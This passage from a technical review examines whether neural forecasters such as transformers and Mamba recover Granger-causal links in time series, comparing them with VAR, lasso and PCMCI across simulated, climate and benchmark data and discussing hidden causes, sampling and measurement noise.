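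In one test example, the network's combined coefficients looked similar to the true ones, and matched them better than the attention map of an ordinary linear transformer did. This is encouraging, but it is one example judged by eye. A natural baseline would be a VAR fitted separately to each window. With two series and five lags, each equation has ten lag coefficients, and 64 steps are enough to estimate them roughly.

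Sultan and Ombao compare a trained network's errors with and without each series. They tested this on three simulated series of 1,000 steps, linked as a chain (A drives B, which drives C), a fork (A drives B and C) or a collider (A and B drive C). Over three random datasets of each kind, the mean AUROC was 1.00 for the fork and the collider and 0.88 for the chain. Each dataset has two true links among six ordered pairs, and the chain's figures are consistent with two perfect rankings and one that placed a true link fifth.

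The links in these simulations have the form $\tanh(|x|)$, so positive and negative source values of the same size have the same effect. In the fork and the collider, where the network scored perfectly, the sources are symmetric around zero, so a VAR cannot detect the links, as in the earlier example of a squared source. Nine datasets with three series each are still a small test. Sultan and Ombao also report that their method recovers the links in a sparse VAR(3), over four random runs, and in a nonlinear system of 20 variables, over two.

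In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues simulated a series with daily, weekly and yearly cycles, holidays and a multiplier, then computed Shapley values for the simulator itself. Their reference answer is therefore the Shapley values that a perfect network should produce, rather than a graph of links.

SHAPformer trains with random parts of its input hidden, so it can forecast from any subset of the inputs. Its importance scores differed from the reference by 1.64 percentage points on average, compared with 5.41 to 11.09 points for an ordinary transformer explained by three standard SHAP methods. The two networks forecast almost equally well, with errors of 0.060 and 0.059, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap. Part of the gap probably arises because the reference accounts for dependencies between inputs, while one of the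 three standard methods assumes that the inputs are independent. SHAPformer also gave practically no importance to two series of pure noise, while two of the three standard methods gave them some. This result depends less on how the reference is defined.

### Relevance scores from a transformer

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test of an attribution, training transformers with one or four layers on simulated series of 50,000 to 1,000,000 steps. They started with a linear dataset with ten variables, lags up to 5 and an expected three direct causes per variable, then changed one property at a time.

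The rivals include three methods that have not come up so far. PCMCI tests whether a past value still correlates with the target once a selected set of other past values is held fixed. DYNOTEARS fits a linear VAR with a sparsity penalty and also allows effects within a time step. VAR-LiNGAM fits a VAR and uses non-Gaussian noise to find the direction of effects within a time step. These are some of the F1 scores for lag-level graphs, averaged over three runs:

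| Simulated data | Transformer | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM | PCMCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 variables, lags up to 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Linear, lags up to 50 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Monotonic functions | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Small neural networks, noise added | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
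| Small neural networks, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Linear, 2 regimes, 1,000,000 steps | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Linear, 10 regimes, 1,000,000 steps | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

On linear data with short lags, the best linear methods do as well as the transformer. The transformer does better when many variables are nonlinearly related and when regimes change. But with ten nonlinearly related variables, PCMCI nearly matches the transformer in two cases and beats it in one, even though the version tested uses partial correlations, which measure linear relationships.

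In the regime test, each regime has its own random graph with about 27 links. Methods that reported no links were scored as missing about 27, so the scoring seems to use one regime's graph at a time. A method that returns a single graph containing every link from both regimes would then have a precision of about one half and an F1 of at most about 0.67. The transformer's F1 of 0.79 suggests that it adjusts to the regime in the window. Its F1 was 0.62 at 50,000 steps and rose with more data, whereas PCMCI's fell from 0.29 to 0.15 because its precision dropped. A longer record makes even tiny deviations from a single constant graph statistically significant.

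Wang and colleagues also read graphs from the attention weights. In one-layer transformers, these graphs were fairly accurate and agreed well with the relevance scores. In deeper transformers, which performed better on nonlinear data and long lags, the attention weights revealed little about the structure, although the relevance scores still worked well.

To check that the relevance scores describe the network, Wang and colleagues shifted each input by one standard deviation and measured how much the forecasts changed. The changes correlated strongly with the scores, most closely on linear data. However, links with medium-strength scores made up a larger share at lag 1 than at longer lags. They interpret this as a bias in the transformer toward the most recent steps, even when true causes lie further back. The recurrent networks of 2021 showed a similar bias, but Wang and colleagues attribute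 the transformer's largely to the design of its attention.

The transformer may not be essential. A small convolutional network did about as well as the deep transformer in many settings. This is expected, because the theorem behind the method applies to any model that fits the data well enough. Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecaster, predicted three linear datasets reasonably well without further training, but its graphs were poor. Training it on those datasets improved both the predictions and the graphs. Giving it a label for each variable also improved both, and even random labels improved the graphs.

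On the more realistic *CausalTime* data, Wang and colleagues used a simpler transformer with one layer, one head and a sparsity penalty on its gradients, because they expected the full version to need more data. These are its variable-level scores beside those of SVAR, a form of VAR, and a small feedforward network:

| Dataset | Transformer AUROC | SVAR AUROC | Feedforward AUROC | Transformer AUPRC | SVAR AUPRC | Feedforward AUPRC |
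|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Traffic | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Medical | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

The transformer has a higher AUROC but a lower AUPRC than SVAR on every dataset. AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, so SVAR may be the better choice for someone who wants only the few most reliable links.

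### How the cutoffs affect the scores

Wang and colleagues don't state how many inputs they kept for each target ($k$) in their main results, but it was almost certainly 3, the average number of causes that the simulator was set to produce. On the basic dataset, the transformer found every true link with a precision of 0.91 and made 2.7 errors on average. Keeping three inputs for each of ten targets gives 30 links. If 27.3 of them are true, the precision is 0.91 and 2.7 links are false, which matches the reported results. The same calculation works for 100 variables.

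This choice uses knowledge that nobody has about real data. With $k=5$, even a perfect ranking of the same dataset would score an F1 of only about 0.71, and with $k=1$ only about 0.54. Wang and colleagues report the same sensitivity to $k$ on linear data when they vary it from 1 to 5, and less sensitivity on nonlinear data. But the rule also makes the linear result look worse than it is. All the true links ranked in the top three for their targets, so false links appear only for variables with fewer than three causes.

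The rival methods mostly ran with their default settings, and some of their low scores seem to come from the cutoff for reporting a link. On nonlinear data with 25 variables, DYNOTEARS had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.05, meaning it reported about three of the 64 true links and no false ones. Its cutoff was too strict for these data, but its ranking may have been good. PCMCI had the opposite problem. It found 82% of the true links, compared with the transformer's 65%, but three quarters of the links it reported were false. Keeping the three strongest links per target from every method would have shown how much of the transformer's lead comes from its ranking.

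The Granger tests were scored on links at specific lags, although they report only links between variables. On the basic dataset, the multivariate test had an F1 of only 0.32, with a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.20. When the maximum lag rose from 5 to 10, 25 and 50, precision fell to 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02. These precisions all equal one divided by the maximum lag, as they would if each link between variables had been marked as present at every lag. If that is what happened, all the links the test reported between variables were true, and its variable-level F1 would be about 0.88.

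The long-lag results have problems too. VAR-LiNGAM scores 0.96 on linear data with lags up to 10 and exactly zero with lags up to 25. An equation with ten variables and 25 lags has 250 coefficients, which a linear regression should estimate precisely from at least 50,000 observations. The zero therefore seems more likely to come from a faulty setting than from a limit of linear models. On nonlinear data with long lags, four competing methods have exactly the same scores and standard deviations as on linear data, so that comparison isn't reliable evidence. The transformer's score of 0.98 on linear data with lags up to 50 is still good evidence that it can find a few true inputs among 500.

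### A weight readout that failed

In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) trained Mamba, a network that reads a series step by step and carries a compressed summary forward, to predict the next value. The simple weight readout $|W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}|$ seemed at first to recover the links in simulated VARs, but it did not hold up as a method for finding links when they tested it with a series of controls.

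The first control replaced Mamba with a linear bottleneck, a linear network that passes the inputs through a few hidden units. Across six simulated datasets with ten runs each, the linear network did as well as Mamba or better every time. On random VAR(1) processes with ten variables, it had a mean AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.93 for Mamba. On a chaotic system with three variables, it scored 0.94 and Mamba scored 0.52. On this evidence, the readout worked because the model was doing a linear regression on the previous time step, and Mamba needed more parameters to do the same thing.

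The next control compared the bottleneck with carefully tuned regressions on 10 or 20 series of 150 or 300 steps, with up to 8 lags. The bottleneck ranked the links better than the best regression in 6 of 48 cases and forecast better in none. The lasso was the best forecaster in all 48 cases and ranked the links best among the regressions in 38. In another set of simulations with 20 variables, the lasso had an AUROC of 0.98 and the bottleneck 0.73.

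The clearest test used Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1996. The variables sit on a ring, like weather stations along a circle of latitude, and follow

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=(x_{i+1}-x_{i-2})\,x_{i-1}-x_i+F$$

where $F$ is a constant forcing. Besides itself, each variable has three direct drivers: the next variable on the ring and the two before it. With ten variables, this makes 30 true links among 90 ordered pairs. Lade and colleagues set $F=10$, which makes the system chaotic, and took 1,500 samples. These are the AUROC scores:

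| Method | AUROC on Lorenz-96 |
|---|---|
| PCMCI | 0.99 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.98 |
| Bivariate Granger | 0.98 |
| Tuned lasso | 0.97 |
| Tuned ridge regression | 0.97 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.97 |
| Bottleneck with separate weights for each lag | 0.92 |
| Mamba weight readout, mean of five runs | 0.72 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.67 |

Linear methods do so well on these equations, which are full of products, partly because the variables have a positive average. Multiplying the equation by $x_i$ and averaging over time and around the ring cancels the product terms and leaves the mean of $x^2$ equal to $F$ times the mean of $x$, so the mean of $x$ is positive when $F$ is. Because $x_{i-1}$ is positive on average, $x_{i+1}$ tends to push $x_i$ up and $x_{i-2}$ tends to pull it down, and a linear coefficient can capture both effects. The scores are high enough that the linear methods must also have ranked many of the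 links from $x_{i-1}$ near the top.

The bivariate Granger test does well here even though it can report indirect links. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so indirect links don't lower the score if they rank below direct ones. Classical methods don't always score well, though. PCMCI+, a variant of PCMCI that also looks for effects within a time step, did worse than the Mamba readout.

Mamba may have learned the system despite its low score of 0.72, because the score uses the product of the input and output weights. That product leaves out everything in between, including the part of the network that carries information forward in time. A relevance score or a derivative would have included that part. The comparison on short series is stronger evidence against the models, because the bottleneck also forecast worse than the regressions there.

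### The climate labels

Lade and colleagues also tested the methods on six monthly climate indices from 1962 to 2024, using links from the research literature as the right answers. Their first list of links included one in each direction between ENSO, an index of sea-surface temperature in the tropical Pacific, and SOI, an index of air pressure. These two indices measure the same phenomenon with opposite signs, so Lade and colleagues later removed the two links as true by definition. The ranking of the methods changed almost completely:

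| Method | AUROC, first list | AUROC, corrected list |
|---|---|---|
| Bivariate Granger | 0.819 | 0.605 |
| Bottleneck with separate weights for each lag | 0.813 | 0.617 |
| Tuned lasso | 0.799 | 0.630 |
| Mamba weight readout | 0.792 | 0.864 |
| PCMCI | 0.771 | 0.704 |
| Tuned ridge regression | 0.729 | 0.617 |

The Granger test fell from first place to last, and the Mamba readout rose from fourth to first. Any method that detects the strong correlation between ENSO and SOI will find the two links between them almost automatically. Reporting these links may not be a mistake in terms of prediction, because two noisy measurements of the same thing can each help to predict the other.

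This ranking also depends on very small differences. Six indices form 30 ordered pairs, of which three are true links and 27 are absent links. AUROC compares each true link with each absent one, which makes 81 comparisons. The Granger test got 49 of these right, and the two methods just above it each got 50. On the original list, it came first by a single comparison, with 118 of 144 correct against 117 for the runner-up.

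By these counts, the original list had six links and the corrected one has three. Removing the two links between ENSO and SOI would leave four, so a third link must also have been removed, and the change in ranking can't be due to those two alone. Lade and colleagues advise against treating even the corrected ranking as evidence of which method finds causes best. They suggest recording whether each link on such a list is causal, true by definition or merely plausible, and checking how the ranking changes when a group of links is left out.

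### More data or better data?

Lade and colleagues found early on that adding data from interventions, in which an experimenter overrides one of the variables, helped the bottleneck more than it helped the lasso. The difference was significant in all twelve combinations of system size and record length, with $p<10^{-5}$ over 20 runs.

The data with interventions were also longer, because each intervention added a stretch of data. Lade and colleagues therefore added a third record, with no interventions but the same length. Compared with this record, the interventions raised the bottleneck's AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.05. They estimate that sample size accounted for roughly 60% of the original advantage. Going from 5 runs to 20 had made the misleading result look more certain, because the lengths differed in every run.

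The type of intervention mattered too. In the original experiments, the chosen variable received a new random value at every step. When Lade and colleagues instead held it constant, which is the standard kind of intervention, the bottleneck's advantage over the lasso averaged 0.002 and was significant in only three of the twelve combinations.

Random values hurt the lasso because a variable does not follow its own equation while the experimenter overrides it, so those time steps add only noise to the regression that predicts it. With ten variables, this lowered the lasso's AUROC by 0.19. Leaving those steps out of that one regression would avoid the problem. The bivariate Granger test, like the bottleneck, gained from the random interventions (by 0.095 with 30 variables), so the remaining effect was not specific to neural networks.

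The bottleneck kept one advantage, in mildly nonlinear simulations with 20 variables and 300 steps, where it beat the best tuned regression in 87% of the comparisons, by 0.12 in AUROC on average. The lasso was better without nonlinearity, and both failed when the nonlinearity was stronger. Lade and colleagues tested this at only one combination of number of variables and series length, so it is hard to say how far the advantage extends.

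### Can both 2026 studies be right?

Wang and colleagues call the transformer a causal learner, while Lade and colleagues conclude that networks trained to predict don't offer a free way to discover causes. The titles contradict each other, but the experiments overlap very little:

| | Wang and colleagues | Lade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | Transformer with one or four layers | Mamba and linear bottlenecks |
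| Readout | Relevance of each input to the forecast | Product of input and output weights |
| Length of the series | 50,000 to 1,000,000 steps in the main simulations | 150 to about 1,900 steps |
| Rival methods | Mostly default settings | Tuned lasso and ridge, among others |
| Main score | F1 after keeping a fixed number of links | AUROC |

The two studies differ even more in observations per candidate input than in series length. In the first study's basic dataset, each target has 50 candidate inputs and at least 1,000 observations per candidate. The second study's short simulations have 80 or 160 candidates and at most 300 steps, or between one and four observations per candidate. With so few observations, a sparse linear model has a large advantage if the links are roughly linear. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their transformer needs a lot of data, even to learn a single nonlinear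 system.

The readouts differ just as much. Relevance scores follow the whole calculation from the inputs to the forecast, whereas the weight product skips the middle of the network, so its failure is not evidence against relevance scores. Relevance scores have worked on very long records, but that is no reason to expect them to work on 300 observations.

On linear data, the two studies mostly agree that the best linear methods do at least about as well as the networks, and that the choice of architecture matters less than one might expect. It is unclear how large the networks' advantage is on nonlinear data. In the first study, the sparse linear method DYNOTEARS ran with a cutoff that discarded nearly all the nonlinear links. In the second, linear methods were almost perfect on Lorenz-96, which is nonlinear.

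Neither study compared relevance scores with a tuned lasso on the same data. A direct test would run both methods on series of a few hundred to a million steps from nonlinear systems, and would either score the full rankings or keep the same number of links from each method. Links like $\tanh(|x|)$ would also be useful to include, because they have no linear part and a lasso on the original values can't find them, however well tuned.

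## When is the classical answer itself wrong?

Most of the simulations so far recorded every relevant series at the right interval and without error. Real data often lack some relevant series, are sampled at the wrong interval and contain measurement errors. A network trained on such data tends to learn the same misleading links as a VAR, because those links help to predict the recorded series. In other cases only the VAR is wrong, because a linear equation with fixed coefficients can't describe the dependence.

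### Errors that a network shares

Suppose hot weather raises sales of cold drinks one day later and sales of fans two days later, and nobody records the temperature. Write $h$ for the temperature, $u$ for drinks and $w$ for fans:

$$u(t)=h(t-1)+\varepsilon_u(t),\qquad w(t)=h(t-2)+\varepsilon_w(t)$$

Let $h$ and the noises be independent of each other and of their own past, each with variance 1. Yesterday's drink sales, $u(t-1)$, contain $h(t-2)$, the temperature that today's fan sales respond to. The regression therefore gives $u(t-1)$ a coefficient of 0.5 and lowers the error variance for $w$ from 2 to 1.5. Drink sales Granger-cause fan sales, but a promotion on drinks would not increase fan sales. If the temperature persisted from day to day, false links would appear in both directions even with equal delays, because each series would contain information about the temperature that the other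 lacks.

How much a hidden cause matters depends on the system. In *Mask2Cause*, Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026) found that hidden causes raised their transformer's scores for links between the affected series in VAR data but had little effect in Lorenz-96 data.

Sampling too slowly can even reverse the direction of every influence. Suppose $x$ drives $y$, $y$ drives $z$, and $z$ drives $x$, each one hour later with a coefficient of 0.8, but the values are recorded only every two hours. In that time each influence moves two places around the loop, so the recorded data follow a VAR in which $x$ drives $z$, $z$ drives $y$, and $y$ drives $x$, each with a coefficient of 0.64.

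Slow sampling can also create or remove a link. In a chain from $x$ to $y$ to $z$ with one-hour delays, sampling every two hours adds a direct arrow from $x$ to $z$. A link disappears if, for example, the source depends on its own previous value with a coefficient of 0.6, and the target depends on its own previous value with −0.6 and on the source's with 0.5. The source's weight over two steps is then $0.5\times0.6-0.6\times0.5=0$.

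Mingming Gong and colleagues showed in 2015 that Granger analysis of a coarsely sampled VAR generally can't recover the original links, although they can be identified under mild conditions if the noise is non-Gaussian. But faster sampling is not always better in practice. When Yi and colleagues shortened the time step in Lorenz-96 from 0.1 to 0.01, the AUROC of a plain VAR fell from 0.83 to 0.57 and that of a recurrent network from 1.00 to 0.67. Consecutive values at the shorter step are nearly identical, so each one adds little new information.

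Measurement noise causes trouble when it affects a mediating variable. Take a chain in which $y(t)=x(t-1)+\varepsilon_y(t)$ and $z(t)=y(t-1)+\varepsilon_z(t)$, where $x$ has no memory and $x$ and both noises have variance 1. A conditional Granger test finds no link from $x$ to $z$, because $y$ already contains everything relevant. Now let the instrument for $y$ add its own noise, also with variance 1, and call the reading $\tilde y$. The best forecast becomes

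$$\hat z(t)=0.5\,\tilde y(t-1)+0.5\,x(t-2)$$

The reading no longer determines $y$, and $x$ provides some of the missing information about the mediator. With 200 observations, the Wald statistic for $x$ would be around 22, far above the 5% threshold. If the noise had a variance of only 0.1, the false coefficient would still be 0.09. Conditioning on a mediator removes an indirect link only to the extent that the mediator is measured accurately.

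Some effects happen within a single time step. In an example from Risser and colleagues, rain in a small watershed may reach the river within hours, but the data are daily. Suppose today's rainfall depends on yesterday's humidity with a coefficient of 0.5, and today's runoff depends on today's rainfall with a coefficient of 0.6. In a VAR with only lagged predictors, humidity has an arrow to runoff with a coefficient of 0.3, and rainfall has none. Risser and colleagues allow same-step predictors for quantities such as annual means, where the cause still precedes the effect but both fall within the same period.

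A good network would learn all these false links too, so its agreement with a VAR does not confirm them. In the examples with the hidden temperature, the loop and the noisy mediator, checking the residuals would not reveal them either. If the noise terms are Gaussian, the recorded data have exactly the same distribution as data from a process in which the false links are real.

### Errors of the linear equation

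The earlier example of wholesale and retail prices shows that differencing can hide much of the link between two series. Suppose the wholesale price follows a random walk, the retail price closes 10% of the gap between them each day, and both have noise of variance 1. Using the gap as a predictor lowers the error variance for the retail price from about 1.105 to 1. A VAR with one lag of the daily changes lowers it only to 1.095. With 200 days of data, a test on the changes at the 5% level would detect the link about a quarter of the time, while a test on the gap itself would almost always detect it.

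Chen and Wang warn that neural forecasters run the same risk if their preprocessing removes the levels. But a flexible network that receives the levels can learn the adjustment, so it may correctly use a link that a VAR in differences misses.

Regime changes can also hide a link. If $x(t-1)$ affects $y(t)$ with a coefficient of 0.5 in the first half of the record and −0.5 in the second, the two effects cancel in a VAR fitted to the whole record, and the estimated coefficient is close to zero. A network could estimate the current sign from its context window.

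Structural breaks can also make unrelated series appear linked. Take two unrelated series that both have a mean of −1 in the first half and 1 in the second, with independent noise of variance 1. A VAR(1) gives each series a coefficient of ⅓ on the other, because the past values of both help identify the current half and therefore its mean. Chen and Wang describe models with breaks at unknown dates and models whose coefficients drift gradually, but both need enough data around each moment to estimate the coefficients there. A single graph for the whole record also doesn't show which links belong to which regime. On data whose graph switched between regimes, Muhammad and colleagues got roughly the union of the regimes' graphs.

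A linear regression can miss nonlinear links entirely, as in the earlier examples with $x^2$ and $\tanh(|x|)$. Adding squared terms would detect those links, but not a dependence on the product $x(t-1)\,z(t-1)$ when $x$ and $z$ are independent and symmetric around zero, because neither variable alone helps predict the target's mean. The regression would have to include the product itself, and ten series with five lags have 1,225 products of two different past values.

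Even a perfect nonlinear Granger test can fail in a system without noise. Risser and colleagues list separability among the requirements for Granger causality, meaning that leaving the source out must remove its information. Suppose $x(t)=f(x(t-1))$ and $y(t)=0.5\,y(t-1)+x(t-1)$. The past of $y$ then reveals $x(t-2)$, which equals $y(t-1)-0.5\,y(t-2)$, and applying $f$ gives $x(t-1)$. The past of $x$ therefore adds nothing to the prediction of $y$, even though $x$ drives $y$. Convergent cross mapping, a method for such systems, instead checks whether the target's history can reconstruct the source.

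Finally, a source may affect only the variance of the target. In the earlier example where $y(t)$ has mean zero and variance $e^{x(t-1)}$, the lowest possible squared error is 1.65 with or without $x$, if $x$ is standard normal. Muhammad and colleagues therefore train their network to predict both a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, with the loss

$$\tfrac12\ln\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

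In this example, knowing $x$ lowers the best average loss from 0.75 to 0.50. The network Mask2Cause uses one token per variable and a learned table of link strengths, which controls how much attention can pass between variables and also provides the scores for the graph. In simulations where all the links affected only the variance, its AUROC was 1.000, while a version trained on squared error, as VARs are, scored 0.521, hardly better than guessing.

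### Eleven methods on imperfect data

The *CausalCompass* benchmark measures how much such problems matter. In more than 110,000 runs, Yi and colleagues tested eleven methods on sparse VARs and on Lorenz-96, first with clean data and then with data altered in eight ways. They added hidden common causes, measurement noise with 1.2 times the variance of each series, noise whose variance drifts, or a trend and a seasonal cycle. They also deleted 40% of the values or made half the series binary. The other two changes only rescale the data, to variance 1 or to the range 0 to 1.

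Of the four neural methods, cMLP and cLSTM are the feedforward and recurrent networks of Tank and colleagues, while CUTS and CUTS+ fill in missing values as they learn the graph. The AUPRC scores below are for ten series with 1,000 steps of VAR data, averaged over five datasets. Guessing would score about 0.11.

| Change to the VAR data | Plain VAR | Lasso Granger | cMLP | cLSTM | CUTS | CUTS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
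| None | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Hidden common causes | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Measurement noise | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Drifting noise variance | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Missing values | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Half the series binary | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Trend and season | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
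| Rescaled to variance 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rescaled to 0–1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

These are the scores for Lorenz-96 with 500 steps and a forcing of 10, where guessing would score about 0.33:

| Change to the Lorenz-96 data | Plain VAR | Lasso Granger | cMLP | cLSTM | CUTS | CUTS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
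| Hidden common causes | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Measurement noise | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Drifting noise variance | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Missing values | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Half the series binary | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Trend and season | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Rescaled to variance 1 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
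| Rescaled to 0–1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

A neural method leads or ties in most rows, but none leads in all of them. The plain VAR did best on linear data with a trend and a season. TSCI, a method for deterministic systems, did best on Lorenz-96 rescaled to 0–1, with a score of 0.77. The networks' scores can also drop sharply when the data change. With 1,000 steps of Lorenz-96, adding a trend and a season lowered cMLP's score from 1.00 to 0.46, but the VAR's only from 0.67 to 0.66. When the coefficients of the linear system drifted strongly, cLSTM fell from 1.00 to 0.34, about as low as the VAR.

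The scores for hidden causes look surprising, since a hidden cause makes false links useful for prediction and no network can see the missing series. Probably the false links were weaker than the real ones and the best settings suppressed them. Picking those settings required the true graph, which nobody has for real data. Yi and colleagues also tried one fixed configuration per method and reached the same main conclusions, but they chose each configuration by its average score against the true graphs.

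The results depend heavily on the learning rate. At low learning rates, cMLP found no links in the clean linear data, but at higher ones it found 98% of them and no false ones. A neural method had the fewest wrong links, or tied for the fewest, in 9, 13 or 15 of 18 scenarios, depending on the range of learning rates for cMLP and cLSTM.

The scoring also put the VAR at a disadvantage. On clean linear data, its average scores and their spread are exactly what you would get from five yes-or-no graphs that all contain the ten true links, two of which also contain one false link. The networks' scores instead fit a full ranking of links. A yes-or-no graph can't rank more certain links above less certain ones, so any false link it includes lowers its score.

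The cutoff for reporting a link made this worse. With hidden causes, the VAR's scores imply about 22 false links beside the ten true ones. When Yi and colleagues ran the same automatic search for a cutoff on every method, the VAR found 84% of the true links in this scenario, and about 8% of the links it reported were false. The network cMLP still did better, finding 98% of the true links and reporting no false ones. On clean linear data, the search took VAR-LiNGAM from chance level to a perfect graph. The search also used the true links, but its results suggest that much of the VAR's deficit came from the cutoff.

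Yi and colleagues also removed parts of cMLP to see why it does well. Averaged over clean data and all eight changes, its AUPRC on linear data was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the plain VAR. Removing the nonlinearity raised it slightly, to 0.82, while removing the sparsity penalty lowered it to 0.52. Without the nonlinearity, cMLP is essentially a sparse VAR with a hierarchical penalty, so its lead over the plain VAR on linear data is better evidence for sparsity than for neural networks. On Lorenz-96, however, removing the nonlinearity lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.44.

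### Diagnostics and nonlinear tests

Classical tools can detect several of these problems. Same-step effects leave correlated residuals. In the rainfall example, the residuals of rainfall and runoff have a correlation of about 0.51, though this doesn't show which affects which. Refitting the VAR on parts of the record exposes a coefficient that changes sign. Risser and colleagues recommend formal tests of stationarity, such as the augmented Dickey-Fuller test. Johansen's procedure estimates how many stationary combinations a set of wandering series has.

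Muhammad and colleagues point out that econometricians have long tested for causality in variance, often using residuals. A simple version regresses the squared residuals of $y$ on past values of $x$. This would detect the link in the example with variance $e^{x(t-1)}$. If the variance were $x(t-1)^2$, the regression would need the square of $x$ as a predictor.

To find nonlinear effects on the mean without guessing their form, Hui, Liu and Song (2025), in *Deep learning based doubly robust test for Granger causality*, combine two networks in a formal test. One predicts $y(t)$ from its own past $\mathbf y_-$, giving the forecast $\hat m$. The other estimates the distribution of the past of $x$, written $\mathbf x_-$, given the past of $y$. The test then computes

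$$S(\mu,\nu)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_t\big(y(t)-\hat m\big)\,e^{i\mu^{\top}\mathbf y_-}\big(e^{i\nu^{\top}\mathbf x_-}-\hat\varphi\big)$$

The exponentials are waves whose direction and frequency depend on $\mu$ and $\nu$, and $\hat\varphi$ is the second network's prediction of the second wave. If $x$ doesn't help to predict the mean of $y$, the forecast error is unrelated to the unpredicted part of any such wave, and $S$ stays small. If $x$ does help, the error is related to the unpredicted part of some waves, whatever the shape of the link between $x$ and $y$. The test takes the largest value over 20 random choices of $\mu$ and $\nu$. To estimate how large a value chance would produce, it multiplies the terms of the sum by random numbers with mean zero and repeats this 1,000 times, without retraining the networks.

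The test is "doubly robust" because the two networks' errors are multiplied together. If each is off by 10%, $S$ is off by on the order of 1%. Without the second network, tests at the 5% level gave false alarms in 15% of simulations with five lags and 1,000 observations, and in 32% with 2,000. With the second network, the false alarm rate stayed between 3.8% and 5.9% in every setting.

In one of the simulations, $y$ depends on the squares of past values of $x$, so there is no linear effect for a linear test to detect. With five lags, the new test detected the link in 55% of runs with 500 observations, 91% with 1,000 and almost all with 2,000. An older nonparametric test detected it in 5%, 45% and 96%. But Hui and colleagues test only two series at a time, so their test can mistake an indirect link for a direct one and would miss the effect of the product of $x$ and $z$. They also test only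 for effects on the mean, so their test would miss an influence on the variance alone.

The *DRGCT* package on PyPI is an independent Python implementation. According to its documentation, the random choice of waves can change the result. In one run on S&P 500 prices and trading volumes with ten lags, the p-value was 0.008. Over 30 runs on the same data, the median was 0.52 and only 7% of runs rejected the null hypothesis. Using more waves reduces this problem, and doubling the median p-value gives a valid but conservative summary of many runs.

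Nonlinear tests aren't always worth the extra computing time. On Lorenz-96, Yi and colleagues replaced the linear test inside PCMCI with a nonlinear one, which took about 1,500 times as long and did about equally well overall. It did better when there were hidden causes, with an AUPRC of 0.56 instead of 0.42.

### When can the reference overrule the network?

A fitted VAR is a better guide to the recorded data than a network only if both use the same series, preprocessing and forecast horizon. The VAR also needs enough lags, and its coefficients should be similar in different parts of the record. If these conditions hold and the VAR shows a clear link after correction for multiple tests, a network without that link has probably failed to learn something useful.

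Rejecting the network's answer takes more evidence when the network shows a link and the VAR finds none. The analyst would need a narrow confidence interval around zero, and would also need to look for nonlinear effects and, if the network predicts more than the mean, for effects on the variance. The tests for these effects are less complete, so a VAR alone should rarely be grounds for rejecting a link that the network shows.

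The classical answer can overrule a network about how the system itself works only if the data also include the common causes, the sampling is fast enough to separate cause from effect, and the mediating variables are measured with little noise. In the Gaussian examples above, no test on the recorded data could confirm any of these conditions, so the evidence has to come from outside the data, such as the known accuracy of a river gauge or the number of hours rain takes to reach it.

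## When network and reference disagree, how can one tell which is wrong?

Suppose an attribution indicates that a network uses $x$ to predict the next value of $z$ in the three-variable process, but the true one-step graph has no link from $x$ to $z$. The reference, the network or the attribution could be wrong, or the network and the reference could be predicting different things, as when the network forecasts two steps ahead and the reference one.

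### Faithful to the network or true to the data?

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two standards for judging an attribution: the process that generated the data, and the inputs that actually influence the model's predictions. An attribution that meets the second standard is called faithful. The two standards can come apart in both directions:

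| | Network ignores $x$ | Network uses $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Readout shows no link | Faithful, matches the data | Unfaithful, matches the data |
| Readout shows a link | Unfaithful, contradicts the data | Faithful, contradicts the data |

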